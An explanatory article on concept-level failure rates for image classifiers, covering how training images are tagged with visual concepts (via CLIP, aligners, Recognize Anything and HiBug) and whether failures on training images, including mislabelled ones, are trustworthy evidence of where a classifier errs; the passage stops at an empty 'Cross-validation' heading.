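# Concept-level failure rates: grouping training images by visual concept to find where a classifier is likely to err

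## What is a concept-level failure rate, and where did the idea come from?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "fox" or "purse". It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of images that people have already labeled with the right class. Developers then usually measure its accuracy, the share of images whose predicted class matches the label, on labeled images held out of training. Each image whose predicted class differs from its label is a failure. A concept-level failure rate is the share of failures among all images that show a particular nameable thing, such as snow or a wheel.

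Failures are counted this way because a classifier can have a high average accuracy and still fail nearly every time on one kind of picture. Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying this problem. Its makers pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water, and the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background and ignoring the bird. For *CB-SLICE* (2026), Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepared a version in which only 44 of 3,696 held-out images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that got all 44 wrong and everything else right would have an accuracy of 98.8%. Its accuracy on waterbirds alone would still be 94.6%, because 775 of the 819 waterbirds are over water.

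Those 44 images are a slice, meaning a subset of images that share some property. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026), a paper on chest X-rays, reserves the term "error slice" for a coherent subset on which a classifier consistently underperforms, and allows one image to belong to several slices. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on text data, gives the usual reason for examining slices rather than individual errors. In ordinary software, a single wrong output is a bug that may be worth fixing. But a machine-learning model always makes some mistakes, and developers judge it by its accuracy over many inputs, so they learn little from a single mistake until they check whether similar inputs fail too.

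### The formula and a ten-image example

A concept, in this field, is a visual property that a person can name: an object, a colour, a material, a setting. Somebody or something has to decide which images show it. The record of that decision is a tag, and a tag can be wrong. In recent work the tags come from a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text how well given words fit a given picture. With the tags in place the rate is a simple fraction:

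$$\text{failure rate}(c) = \frac{\text{failures among images tagged with } c}{\text{all images tagged with } c}$$

Take an invented classifier that tells dogs from wolves, and ten images with three possible tags.

| Image | Given label | Predicted class | Tags | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | dog | grass, collar | no |
| 2 | dog | dog | grass | no |
| 3 | dog | wolf | snow, collar | yes |
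| 4 | dog | dog | grass, collar | no |
| 5 | dog | wolf | snow | yes |
| 6 | dog | dog | collar | no |
| 7 | wolf | wolf | snow | no |
| 8 | wolf | wolf | snow | no |
| 9 | wolf | dog | grass | yes |
| 10 | wolf | wolf | grass | no |

The classifier fails on three of ten images, an overall failure rate of 30%. Four images are tagged "snow" and the classifier fails on two of them, so the failure rate for snow is 50%. The rate is 20% for grass (one failure in five images) and 25% for collar (one in four). Snow is the only concept with a failure rate above the overall rate.

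Image 3 shows a dog with a collar standing in snow, so it counts under both snow and collar. Because of such overlaps, the three concepts' totals add up to thirteen images and four failures, although there are only ten images and three failures. Image 3 is also the only failure among the collared animals, so the rate for collar would be zero without it.

The choice of comparison matters too. The overall rate of 30% already includes the snow images, which pull it up. Among the six images without snow the classifier fails once, or 17% of the time, and next to that figure the 50% looks worse. (With four images, of course, one different prediction would move the rate for snow by 25 percentage points.)

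### Class accuracy, confidence and importance

Developers already have per-class accuracy, which groups images by label. In the example, the classifier is right on four of six dogs and three of four wolves, but a developer couldn't tell from either number that snow matters. Grouping by concept is useful because a concept cuts across classes, but this also means that its failure rate is an average that can hide differences between them. The 50% failure rate for snow combines two dogs, both misclassified, with two wolves, both classified correctly. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing images within one class. They look for an attribute where the images that have it show a much higher error rate than those that lack it. Among the dogs, the error rate is 100% with snow and 0% without it.

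A concept-level failure rate covers a group of images that share a concept, unlike a confidence score, which summarises the probabilities the classifier gives each class for a single image. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026), a paper on finding images that a classifier is likely to get wrong, uses several such scores. The simplest is one minus the highest probability. Another, DeepGini, is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If the classifier gives "wolf" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the first score is 0.1 and the second 0.18; at 0.5 each, both scores are 0.5, the highest value possible with two classes. Neither calculation needs the right label, so both work on any new image, whereas a failure rate has to be counted on labelled images. But a classifier can be confident and wrong. It may well give "wolf" 0.9 for a dog in the snow, and a record of past failures in snow would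 then show a risk that the score misses. The record also gives the developer a named concept to act on, in this case snow.

Of these, importance is the easiest to confuse with a failure rate. A concept's importance is how much the prediction would change if the concept appeared or disappeared. Konforti and colleagues can measure this directly because they study concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a list of concepts and then predict the class from that list. They switch one predicted concept on or off and record how much the class probabilities change. A very important concept can have a low failure rate. For example, a water background pushes a classifier towards "waterbird", which is the right answer for most pictures of water. Conversely, if collars mostly appear in blurred photos, "collar" will have a high failure rate even if collars don't affect the classifier's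 predictions.

### From hand-labelled attributes to automatic tags

The idea of describing a classifier's failures in ordinary words predates the models that now do the tagging. In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) proposed giving each vision system a "specification sheet" of the conditions in which it tends to fail, such as harsh lighting or a face turned away from the camera. They studied two classifiers, one that identified 60 celebrities with an average accuracy of 55% and one that identified 37 animal species with an average accuracy of 40%. The images had yes-or-no labels for a fixed set of attributes, 73 for the faces and 85 for the animals. An algorithm then grouped the misclassified images so that a short list of attributes separated each group from the correctly classified images. For example, one group contained animals that are small and not strong.

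The sheet listed combinations of attributes and gave no failure rate for each attribute. Still, it raised two questions that matter for any later method: whether people can apply the descriptions, and whether the descriptions help predict errors. Crowd workers who read a description could tell whether an image fitted it 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that combined several sheets with the classifier's own confidence scored 0.68 on faces, against 0.64 for confidence alone, on a scale where 1 means flagging every failure and nothing else. On animals, both scored 0.77.

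Four years later, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, measured failure rates for different kinds of content. Their system captioned photographs, and a caption counted as a failure if crowd workers found it unsatisfactory. Workers also corrected the list of objects and activities in each of 1,000 images, and the researchers used the corrected object lists to sort the images into 30 clusters. Workers were satisfied with 57.8% of captions overall, but with 80.0% in the baseball cluster and only 45.5% in a cluster around the words "man", "phone" and "tie". When the researchers rebuilt the clusters using words from the system's own object detector, satisfaction in the baseball cluster fell to 62.8%. They took the drop as a hint that the detector often reports baseball where there is none. Only the source of the labels had changed, so failure rates based on machine tags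 can be misleading.

The formula itself appears in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), under the name "error rate of a cluster". Instead of crowd labels, they used the internal features of a second neural network. They trained this network to withstand small changes to its input designed to fool it, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. They studied a standard classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier failed on 30.85% of images labelled "purse", and on 41.79% of those where one particular feature was weak. Heatmaps suggested that this feature responds to buckles.

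Singla and colleagues also report that the images with the weak feature accounted for 64% of all purse failures. These figures imply that such images made up about 47% of purse images and that the classifier failed on about 21% of the rest. It was thus about twice as likely to fail on a purse with no visible buckle as on a purse with one.

"Buckle" is a person's interpretation of a numbered feature, and the feature comes from a different network from the one being studied. Singla and colleagues therefore suggest treating such features as attributes of the data, which the failing classifier may or may not use. They ran the analysis on the training set, as later work has also done, because it has about 1,300 images per class, compared with 50 in ImageNet's validation set.

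Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) returned to human labels in *ImageNet-X*, using fifty times as many images as Nushi and colleagues. Trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of sixteen factors, including pose, background, colour, texture and lighting, set it apart. They marked pose on about four images in five, which made it nearly useless for telling images apart, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept only one main factor per image. For each factor, they divided the failure rate on its images by the overall failure rate. A result of 1 means that the classifier fails on those images at its average rate.

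One of the networks tested was a vision transformer, a widely used type, with an average accuracy of 84%. Its failure rates for texture, occlusion (something blocks the view of the object) and subcategory (an unusual breed or type) were 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate of about 16%, or roughly one in three. Some of the groups are small: texture is the main factor for 283 images and blocking by another object for 80. The sixteen factors are also broad. "Texture" means that an object's surface is unusual for its class, as with a shorn sheep, and "background" means that the setting is unusual, but doesn't specify whether it is snow, sand or a kitchen.

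Concepts as specific as snow and sand require a far larger vocabulary, and paying annotators to check thousands of words against every image is hardly practical, so researchers used models to do the labelling. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), a captioning model supplied the descriptions. Each caption served as a hypothesis about when the classifier fails, and the next step was to measure that hypothesis's failure rate. Others tagged the images first and then searched for tags or combinations of tags on which the classifier does badly. For example, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues used a ready-made tagging model in *PRIME* (2023). *GH-ESD* (2025) calls this approach "tag-then-slice".

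Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compute the rate on the training set and call their version the Concept Failure Ratio (CFR). A concept's CFR is the fraction of the training images tagged with it that the classifier gets wrong. The tags come from CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and texts into one space, where matching images and texts lie close together. The CFRs of the ten concepts closest to a new, unlabelled image then help to estimate how likely the classifier is to fail on it.

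## How are images tagged with concepts?

*A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) introduced the tagging procedure used for the CFR, originally to pick a varied set of images for people to label. The procedure uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings. A developer can therefore score how well almost any word matches any picture by comparing their embeddings, without first training a detector for that word.

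### Ranking concepts with CLIP

The first step is to collect candidate concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues take theirs from Visual Genome, a dataset whose images are annotated with objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It covers more than 100,000 kinds of object and 40,000 kinds of attribute. General word collections such as WordNet would also supply candidates, but many of their entries name things that no photograph can show.

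Each candidate then goes into short phrases, or prompts, such as "A photo of a standard poodle" and "A drawing of a standard poodle". CLIP's text network produces an embedding for each prompt, and the average of these embeddings represents the concept. Averaging helps because CLIP's scores shift with the wording of a prompt. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, went further for settings such as "in a tree". They combined every prompt template with the name of every ImageNet class and averaged thousands of embeddings, so that the result would not depend on any one kind of object. (They got similar results by simply writing "object".)

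Next, the procedure compares every training image with every concept. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

$$s(x,c)=\frac{u_x\cdot v_c}{\lVert u_x\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

Here $u_x$ is CLIP's embedding of image $x$ and $v_c$ is the averaged embedding of concept $c$. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The ten concepts with the highest similarity become the image's tags.

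Take the collared dog in the snow from the ten-image example, and suppose that the dog is also on a leash. Twelve of the candidates might score as follows (the scores are invented, and all other candidates score lower than "leash"):

| Rank | Concept | Similarity | In the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | husky | 0.312 | yes |
| 2 | snow | 0.301 | yes |
| 3 | dog | 0.297 | yes |
| 4 | wolf | 0.288 | no |
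| 5 | dog collar | 0.281 | yes |
| 6 | fur | 0.274 | yes |
| 7 | snowbank | 0.270 | yes |
| 8 | paw | 0.262 | yes |
| 9 | sled | 0.255 | no |
| 10 | pine tree | 0.251 | no |
| 11 | leash | 0.250 | yes |
| far below | wheel | 0.174 | no |

The first ten concepts become tags, including "sled" and "pine tree", though the image contains neither. Both often appear in pictures of huskies, which alone could raise their scores. The leash is visible but misses the top ten by 0.001, partly because near-synonyms such as "snow" and "snowbank" each take a place. The procedure ignores the scores once it has picked the ten, so this image counts as one full image towards the CFR of "pine tree", just as it does for "husky". Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried giving the similarity scores to their failure predictor as extra information, but its performance didn't improve.

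The best match in the table scores only 0.312. Low scores are normal because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes as cones. A similarity of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean a 30% chance that the concept is present. The CFR depends only on the order of the scores.

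Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose ten concepts per image after a quick manual check. They sampled images from each dataset and read down the ranked concepts to find where the rest became mostly noise. They left a systematic search for the best number to future work because of the computation it would require. They use ten for every dataset, so a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a frog gets as many tags as a detailed photograph of a street.

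Finally, the procedure pools the tags of all training images and removes duplicates to form the representative concept set. It compares new images only with concepts in this set, which saves time and ensures that every tag on a new image has a CFR, since at least one training image carries the same tag. But a concept that never reached the top ten for any training image can't become a tag, however prominent it is in a new image.

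### Tagging new images through the aligner

Training images get their tags from CLIP's embeddings. For new images, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the classifier's internal representation instead of running CLIP. This representation is the list of numbers that the classifier computes from the image just before its final step. A linear map, called the aligner, turns the list into an estimate of CLIP's embedding of the same image.

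The idea comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who found that such maps work surprisingly well between many kinds of vision network. To fit one, a developer runs both the classifier and CLIP on the $N$ training images. This gives a representation $f(x)$ and a CLIP embedding $g(x)$ for each image. The aligner multiplies $f(x)$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector $b$. Fitting it means finding the values of $W$ and $b$ that make the average squared error as small as possible:

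$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left\lVert W^{\top}f(x)+b-g(x)\right\rVert^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each of the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding. Moayeri and colleagues chose a linear map because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the representation while translating it.

The aligner saves time only if the classifier has to run anyway. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues needed 105 seconds to run the classifier and 36 seconds to run CLIP, so using CLIP directly is faster if only the tags are needed. But a tool that predicts failures also needs the classifier's output. In that case, the aligner adds almost nothing to the 105 seconds, while CLIP would add 36.

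An aligner's fit is usually measured by R-squared, the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map reproduces. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average embedding. *CAFD* reports values of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 0.72 on ImageNet. The fit may be worse on ImageNet because its images are more varied. Moayeri and colleagues found that the fit also suffers when the map goes from a short list of numbers to a longer one, but that can't be the cause here, because the ImageNet classifier's representation has 2,048 numbers, four times as many as CLIP's embedding.

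R-squared doesn't measure how many of the ten tags stay the same after the translation. With 28% of the variation unexplained on ImageNet, concepts as close as "pine tree" and "leash" in the example could easily change places. Tagging the same images both ways and counting the tags that agree would test this directly.

There is some indirect evidence that the tags reflect what is in the images. In their January paper, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues scored the diversity of image sets by how evenly their tags were spread over different concepts. The rank correlation between this score and geometric diversity, an established measure that uses no words, was 0.90 to 0.98 with CLIP and 0.76 to 0.94 with SigLIP, a similar vision-language model. They attribute the lower SigLIP correlations mainly to its aligners' poorer fit, which suggests that a few points of R-squared can matter. However, they varied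 the diversity of their test sets by adding classes, so tags that captured only an image's class would probably have produced high correlations too.

Moayeri and colleagues tested individual concepts on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs with human labels for attributes such as wheels and ears. They used an aligner to map a standard network's representation into CLIP's space, then checked whether images with an attribute scored higher on it than images without it. The result was about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Object parts scored close to 1 and colours scored lowest. This test compares images on one concept, while tagging compares concepts on one image, but it still gives some reason to trust the tag "wheel" more than the tag "white".

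The aligner's tags may differ from CLIP's, particularly on images that the classifier gets wrong. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) fitted an aligner to a classifier trained on RIVAL10's ten classes. They examined images that the classifier got wrong but CLIP got right by choosing the closest class name. For about 40% of these, the class name closest to the aligner's output differed from CLIP's choice. They conclude that in such cases the error probably lies in the classifier's internal representation. If a classifier represents a dog in the snow much as it represents wolves, the aligner's tags will reflect that mistake. The CFR is computed with one tagger and applied with another, and the two may disagree most on the images that a developer wants to find.

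### From rank to presence

When an image is tagged with its ten highest-scoring concepts, a missing "leash" tag may mean that there is no leash or only that ten other concepts scored higher. One remedy is to give each concept its own threshold. For an image search tool, Moayeri and colleagues counted a concept as present when its similarity was at least a chosen number of standard deviations above that concept's average over the dataset, and as absent when it was equally far below. Suppose "leash" averages 0.18 and "sled" averages 0.21, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. If a concept must score two standard deviations above its average, the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.27, so the dog's picture passes for "leash" with 0.250 and fails for "sled" with 0.255. This would correct both mistakes in the table, but someone has to choose the number of standard deviations, and a poor choice would create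 new mistakes.

Separate thresholds also avoid CLIP's difficulty with negation. To find orange cats that are not indoors, Moayeri and colleagues looked for images with high scores for the cat and its colour and a low score for "indoors", rather than giving CLIP the whole phrase.

Another option is a model trained to output a separate yes or no for each tag. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Recognize Anything*, built one with a list of 6,449 tags for objects, scenes, attributes and actions, or 4,585 after merging synonyms. They picked the tags by hand from the 10,000 most frequent words in 14 million captions. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so they used an early version of the model to fill in missing tags. After some automatic cleaning, a set of 4 million images had about 40 million tags, up from 12 million. The finished model can also use CLIP's text network to recognize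 tags that are not on its list.

Zhang and colleagues compared the tagging model with CLIP, using thresholds to turn CLIP's scores into yes-or-no answers. Precision is the share of a model's tags that are right, and recall is the share of the correct tags that it finds.

| Test images | Recognize Anything: precision / recall | CLIP: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 214 common categories | 80.3% / 75.7% | 77.9% / 52.9% |
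| Scenes with many small objects | 53.2% / 50.0% | 30.3% / 5.3% |
| 200 categories outside the tag list | 53.8% / 54.3% | 67.5% / 46.5% |

CLIP and Recognize Anything are about equally precise on common categories, but CLIP misses nearly half of the categories present, and almost all of them in crowded scenes. CLIP is more precise only on categories outside Recognize Anything's list. These results don't carry over directly to the CFR, which uses a fixed ten tags and no threshold. But they suggest that CLIP's scores depend mainly on what dominates a picture, which is a problem if a small object in the background causes the failure.

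PRIME, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, takes its tags from Recognize Anything. Because an image can have any number of tags, PRIME can select images by combinations of present and absent tags. It works on one class at a time and ignores tags that appear on fewer than 50, 100 or 200 of the class's images, depending on the dataset, which leaves about 100 tags per class. Each tag applies to the whole image, so adjectives are ambiguous. Rezaei and colleagues point out that "white" on a picture of a fox may refer to the background.

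### Questions proposed by a language model

Recognize Anything uses the same tag list for every task, whereas *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) generates a new list for each one. The user asks ChatGPT something like "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" and gets back attributes such as age and hair colour. ChatGPT doesn't have access to the dataset, so the possible values come from BLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. To save time, HiBug clusters similar images and asks BLIP about a few representatives ("What is the hair colour of the person in the image?"). The pooled answers become the list of values. BLIP then assigns every image in the dataset the best-fitting value for each attribute, much as CLIP matches words to pictures.

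Each image has one value per attribute, so a concept is compared only with other values of the same attribute. "Blond" is compared with "brown" and "black", but not with "beard" or "kitchen". Absence is also easy to record, because an attribute can have the value "no", as in "beard: no".

HiBug's weak point is its list of concepts. Chen and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark whose makers had deliberately made one kind of object rare in the training data. HiBug named the rare object, or gave a synonym, in 66.6% of 99 problems, or 80.8% if narrower answers count, such as "latte" when the rare object was coffee. To succeed, it had to have the right concept on its list and tag images with it well enough for the problem to show. Chen and colleagues warn that for uncommon tasks the language model may not come up with relevant attributes at all.

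*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), which shares two authors with HiBug, reports further faults in the earlier method. HiBug's values for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different groups. Under "wheel", some values described shape and others colour. HiBug's attributes also focused on the main object and neglected the background.

HiBug2 prompts GPT with pairs of images from the dataset to get attributes that distinguish them. It also prompts for attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT drafts a list of values for each attribute and extends it after being given a sample of the images. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, then assigns each image one value per attribute, with "not visible" as an option where an attribute doesn't apply. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including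 its lighting and sharpness. One attribute is whether the background is similar in colour to the main object, a relation between two parts of the image that a one-word tag could hardly express.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the tags from general taggers such as Recognize Anything vary too much from image to image to form coherent groups. PRIME's minimum count partly addresses this by removing rare tags.

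*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of aligner as the CFR, but a language model and a vision-language model propose candidate descriptions suited to each image and its predicted class. This makes sense for explaining a single prediction, but to compute a failure rate, every image must be checked against the same list. Otherwise the images without a "snow" tag would include some that show no snow and others that were never checked for it.

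### A short list from experts

The smallest vocabularies come from people who know the task. Hu and colleagues work with 18 concepts and a dictionary that states which of them are relevant to each class. For a truck, these are wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall; for a frog, only wet. (They derived the dictionary from RIVAL10's labels, as a stand-in for what experts would normally supply.)

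Hu and colleagues also compare pairs of concepts, which avoids deciding whether any one concept is present. The statement "metallic > ears" is true if the image, mapped through the aligner, is closer to "metallic" than to "ears". A truck has six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons that should be true. They then look for comparisons that hold less often among misclassified trucks than among correctly classified ones.

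A false comparison is easy to interpret because the dictionary lists the expected answer in advance. But "metallic > ears" can be true of a picture that shows neither metal nor ears. The 18 concepts also describe only the objects themselves, not settings such as snow or grass, so they can't describe any problem this classifier might have with backgrounds.

### Combinations, cost and specialist subjects

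The methods differ most in what they record about each image:

| Source of tags | Record for each image | Absence | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ranking | the ten closest concepts | unclear: a missing concept may have ranked eleventh | only among the ten |
| Recognize Anything | any number of tags | yes, unless the tagger missed something | any mix of present and absent tags |
| HiBug and HiBug2 | one value per attribute | yes, through values such as "no" | any mix of values |
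| Expert dictionary | which of two concepts is closer | no | several comparisons at once |

CLIP can also score a combination as a single phrase. When Moayeri and colleagues tried "red food", the top-ranked ImageNet classes included the American lobster, and uncooked lobsters scored lowest within that class. But the phrase has to be among the candidates from the start, whereas a developer can combine separate tags afterwards.

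CLIP is by far the fastest option for a large training set. At the speed Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured, it would process ImageNet's 1.28 million training images in about 15 minutes. HiBug2 needs around six seconds per image, or roughly half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 queries running in parallel. At that rate, ImageNet would take about 64 hours. The two setups use different hardware, though, and newer models may be faster than GPT-4V. HiBug2 gets all its attributes from one query, whereas HiBug takes longer with each added attribute. Because the tags describe only the images, a developer can reuse them for the next version of the classifier.

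All of these methods have difficulty with specialist subjects. Recognize Anything has trouble with counting and with fine distinctions, such as those between car models or bird species. Rezaei and colleagues expect PRIME to do worse in fields like medical imaging until taggers for those fields exist. For the CLIP ranking, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues recommend replacing Visual Genome with a collection of concepts from the relevant field. Experts can also supply the right words. But a new word list doesn't change CLIP's embeddings, so the tags will be poor if CLIP's training data contained few images matching those words.

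## Can failures on the training images be trusted as evidence?

Training corrects a classifier's errors on its training images, so they are an odd place to look for its weaknesses. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compute the CFR on them because their labels are already known. The training set is also usually much larger than any held-out set. In ImageNet, a concept that appears in one image in 10,000 would appear about 128 times in the training set and five times in the validation set. Computing the rates takes little extra computation, since fitting the aligner already requires running both the classifier and CLIP on every training image. The test images stay unused, so they can be used later to check whether the rates predict anything.

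Singla et al., Hu et al. and Rezaei et al. also look for patterns in training failures. Youbi Idrissi et al. used ImageNet's validation images instead. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo et al. (2023) define the task as finding weak slices among test images. They group test images whose predictions depend on the training set in similar ways, so the training images help to explain failures on held-out images.

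### How many failures are left to count?

Suppose a classifier gets 99.5% of 50,000 training images right, as a network trained for long enough on a set like CIFAR-10 may do. It fails on 250 images. With ten tags per image, there are 500,000 image-tag pairs, and 2,500 of them involve a failure. If the representative concept set contains 5,000 concepts, the average concept has 100 images and 0.5 failures, so many concepts will have a CFR of zero. For a concept with 100 images, a single failure raises the CFR from zero to 1%, twice the overall failure rate. Because each failure carries ten tags, one odd image can move ten concepts up the ranking at once.

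Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also fit their failure predictor to training images, so it too would have only 250 failures to learn from. It is unclear whether their classifiers made so few errors on training images, because the May 2026 version of *CAFD* gives the size of each training set but not the classifier's accuracy on it. The closest figure is the number of groups of similar failures, 319 for CIFAR-10, but the grouping method pools failures from the training and test sets. The CFRs for CIFAR-10 could therefore be based on a few hundred training failures or several thousand. The full predictor beat its baselines on test images, but it also uses the classifier's outputs and the labels of similar training images, so this is only weak evidence of the quality of the CFRs alone.

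A shortage of failures is less likely on ImageNet, where classifiers often fall well short of fitting the training set. Singla and colleagues studied one that failed on about 400 training images of purses alone. Rezaei and colleagues had plenty of failures because they fine-tuned their network, which had already learned from unlabelled images, for only five passes through Living17, a set of 88,400 photographs of 17 kinds of animal. The network misclassified 18% of the foxes.

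Rezaei and colleagues' results suggest that training failures can be good evidence when there are enough of them. Using PRIME, they found 132 combinations of tags in Living17 for which accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower than for the rest of the class. When they collected unseen images with the same tags, accuracy was still at least 25 points lower for about 86% of the combinations. Across several datasets and settings, the correlation between the drop on training images and the drop on unseen ones was 0.60 to 0.85. However, these classifiers had trained only briefly, and training failures could be a much worse guide to failures on unseen images for a network with 99.5% training accuracy.

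### Wrong labels among the failures

Some failures are correct predictions on mislabeled images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) traced one ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. The image counts as a failure when a classifier correctly predicts "sidewinder". If the image is tagged "sand", the wrong label then raises the failure rate for sand.

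Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation set from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the images show nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. For example, one picture labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a classifier predicts "computer keyboard" for this image, the prediction counts as a failure even though the image does show a keyboard. Concepts that are common in cluttered scenes, such as "desk", could have high failure rates for this reason alone.

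An earlier audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gave lower figures. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, showed each one to five crowd workers, and counted it as an error if fewer than three accepted it. They found errors in 0.54% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set, 5.85% in CIFAR-100's and 5.83% in ImageNet's validation set. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm passed over. Of the 54 errors in CIFAR-10, the workers agreed on a replacement for only 18. For another 32, no answer won a majority, so many of these images are probably ambiguous rather than plainly mislabelled.

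All of these figures are for held-out images. Less is known about the training labels, which matter for the CFR. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an automatic check in which models classified ImageNet training images they had not been trained on. Their predictions matched about 90% of the labels. The other 10% must include both wrong labels and wrong predictions, in unknown proportions.

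Wrong labels are more common among failures than in the dataset as a whole. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation set using the new annotations. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, failed on about a quarter of the images. Of these failures, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the share was 61%. Only 11% of those images were what a developer would hope to find: correctly labelled pictures with a single labelled object that no classifier could name. (An older relabelling gives higher shares of wrong labels, and the two disagree about 14% of the images.)

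Guo relates these quantities with a short formula:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of failures that have a wrong label, $\pi$ is the share of images in the whole set that have a wrong label, $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled images on which the classifier fails, and $f$ is its overall failure rate. If the classifier improves while $\pi$ and $c$ stay the same, $f$ falls and wrongly labelled images make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

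If CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong as often as Northcutt and colleagues found for its test labels, 270 of the 50,000 training images are mislabelled, which is more than the 250 training failures. Guo found that a typical CIFAR-10 classifier fails on about half of the mislabelled test images. If that held for the training set too, 135 of the 250 failures, or 54%, would come from wrong labels. But on held-out images, Guo found that wrong labels accounted for 5.0% to 6.5% of failures among classifiers with accuracies of 92% to 94.5%.

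The 54% may be too high, because a large network can memorise the wrong label for a particular training image. If the classifier had memorised nine in ten of the wrong labels, only 27 of the 250 failures would come from them. But memorising also hides errors, because the classifier gives the wrong answer for those images and the CFR counts them as successes. This would matter more on CIFAR-100. At the test set's error rate, 50,000 training images would include 2,925 doubtful labels, and a classifier with only 250 failures must give the doubtful label for at least 2,675 of them.

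A person could check the 250 failures by hand in a day or so, which seems worth doing before acting on a high CFR. Finding the memorised labels among the 49,750 apparent successes is much harder. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) offers an automatic method that also proposes corrections. In CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, the class closest to an image, apart from its given label, was the true class for 77–93% of the wrong labels. The figure was 39–65% for CIFAR-100N, the equivalent with 100 classes, so automatic corrections would introduce many new errors there.

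### Using held-out images instead

An alternative is to count failures on held-out images. A small held-out set can contain more failures than a large training set. Mehra, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks*, report 95.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, the type of network Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used. That is 456 failures on the 10,000 test images, compared with 250 in the example's training set, which is five times as large.

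Measuring failure rates on images outside the training set requires more labeled images. Images that a developer holds out can't be used to train the classifier, and someone has to label any new ones. Testing how well the rates predict failures requires a further set. Rare concepts remain a problem, since a concept with five images gives a very uncertain rate.

Held-out images should also resemble the images the classifier will be used on. *Find, Count and Fix* tests how much this matters on CIFAR-10. For ordinary held-out images, the rate of disagreement between prediction and label was 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points above the share of wrong labels in the training set. Adding random noise to the held-out images' pixels widened the gap to between 13 and 19 points. A failure rate measured on clean photographs could therefore be far too low for a noisy camera.

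Holding images out doesn't remove every label problem either. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, a classifier can learn it and repeat it on new images. For example, if they labelled most huskies in snow as wolves, the classifier would probably answer "wolf" for new huskies in snow, and those answers would be scored as correct because the held-out images had the same wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled test images, larger networks agreed with the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but they did worse once the labels had been corrected.

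A developer can combine both kinds of evidence by searching the training set for suspicious concepts and then checking only those on held-out images, as Rezaei and colleagues did. This check needs fewer labelled images than a full search, but it can't find a weakness that caused no failures in the training set.

### Cross-validation

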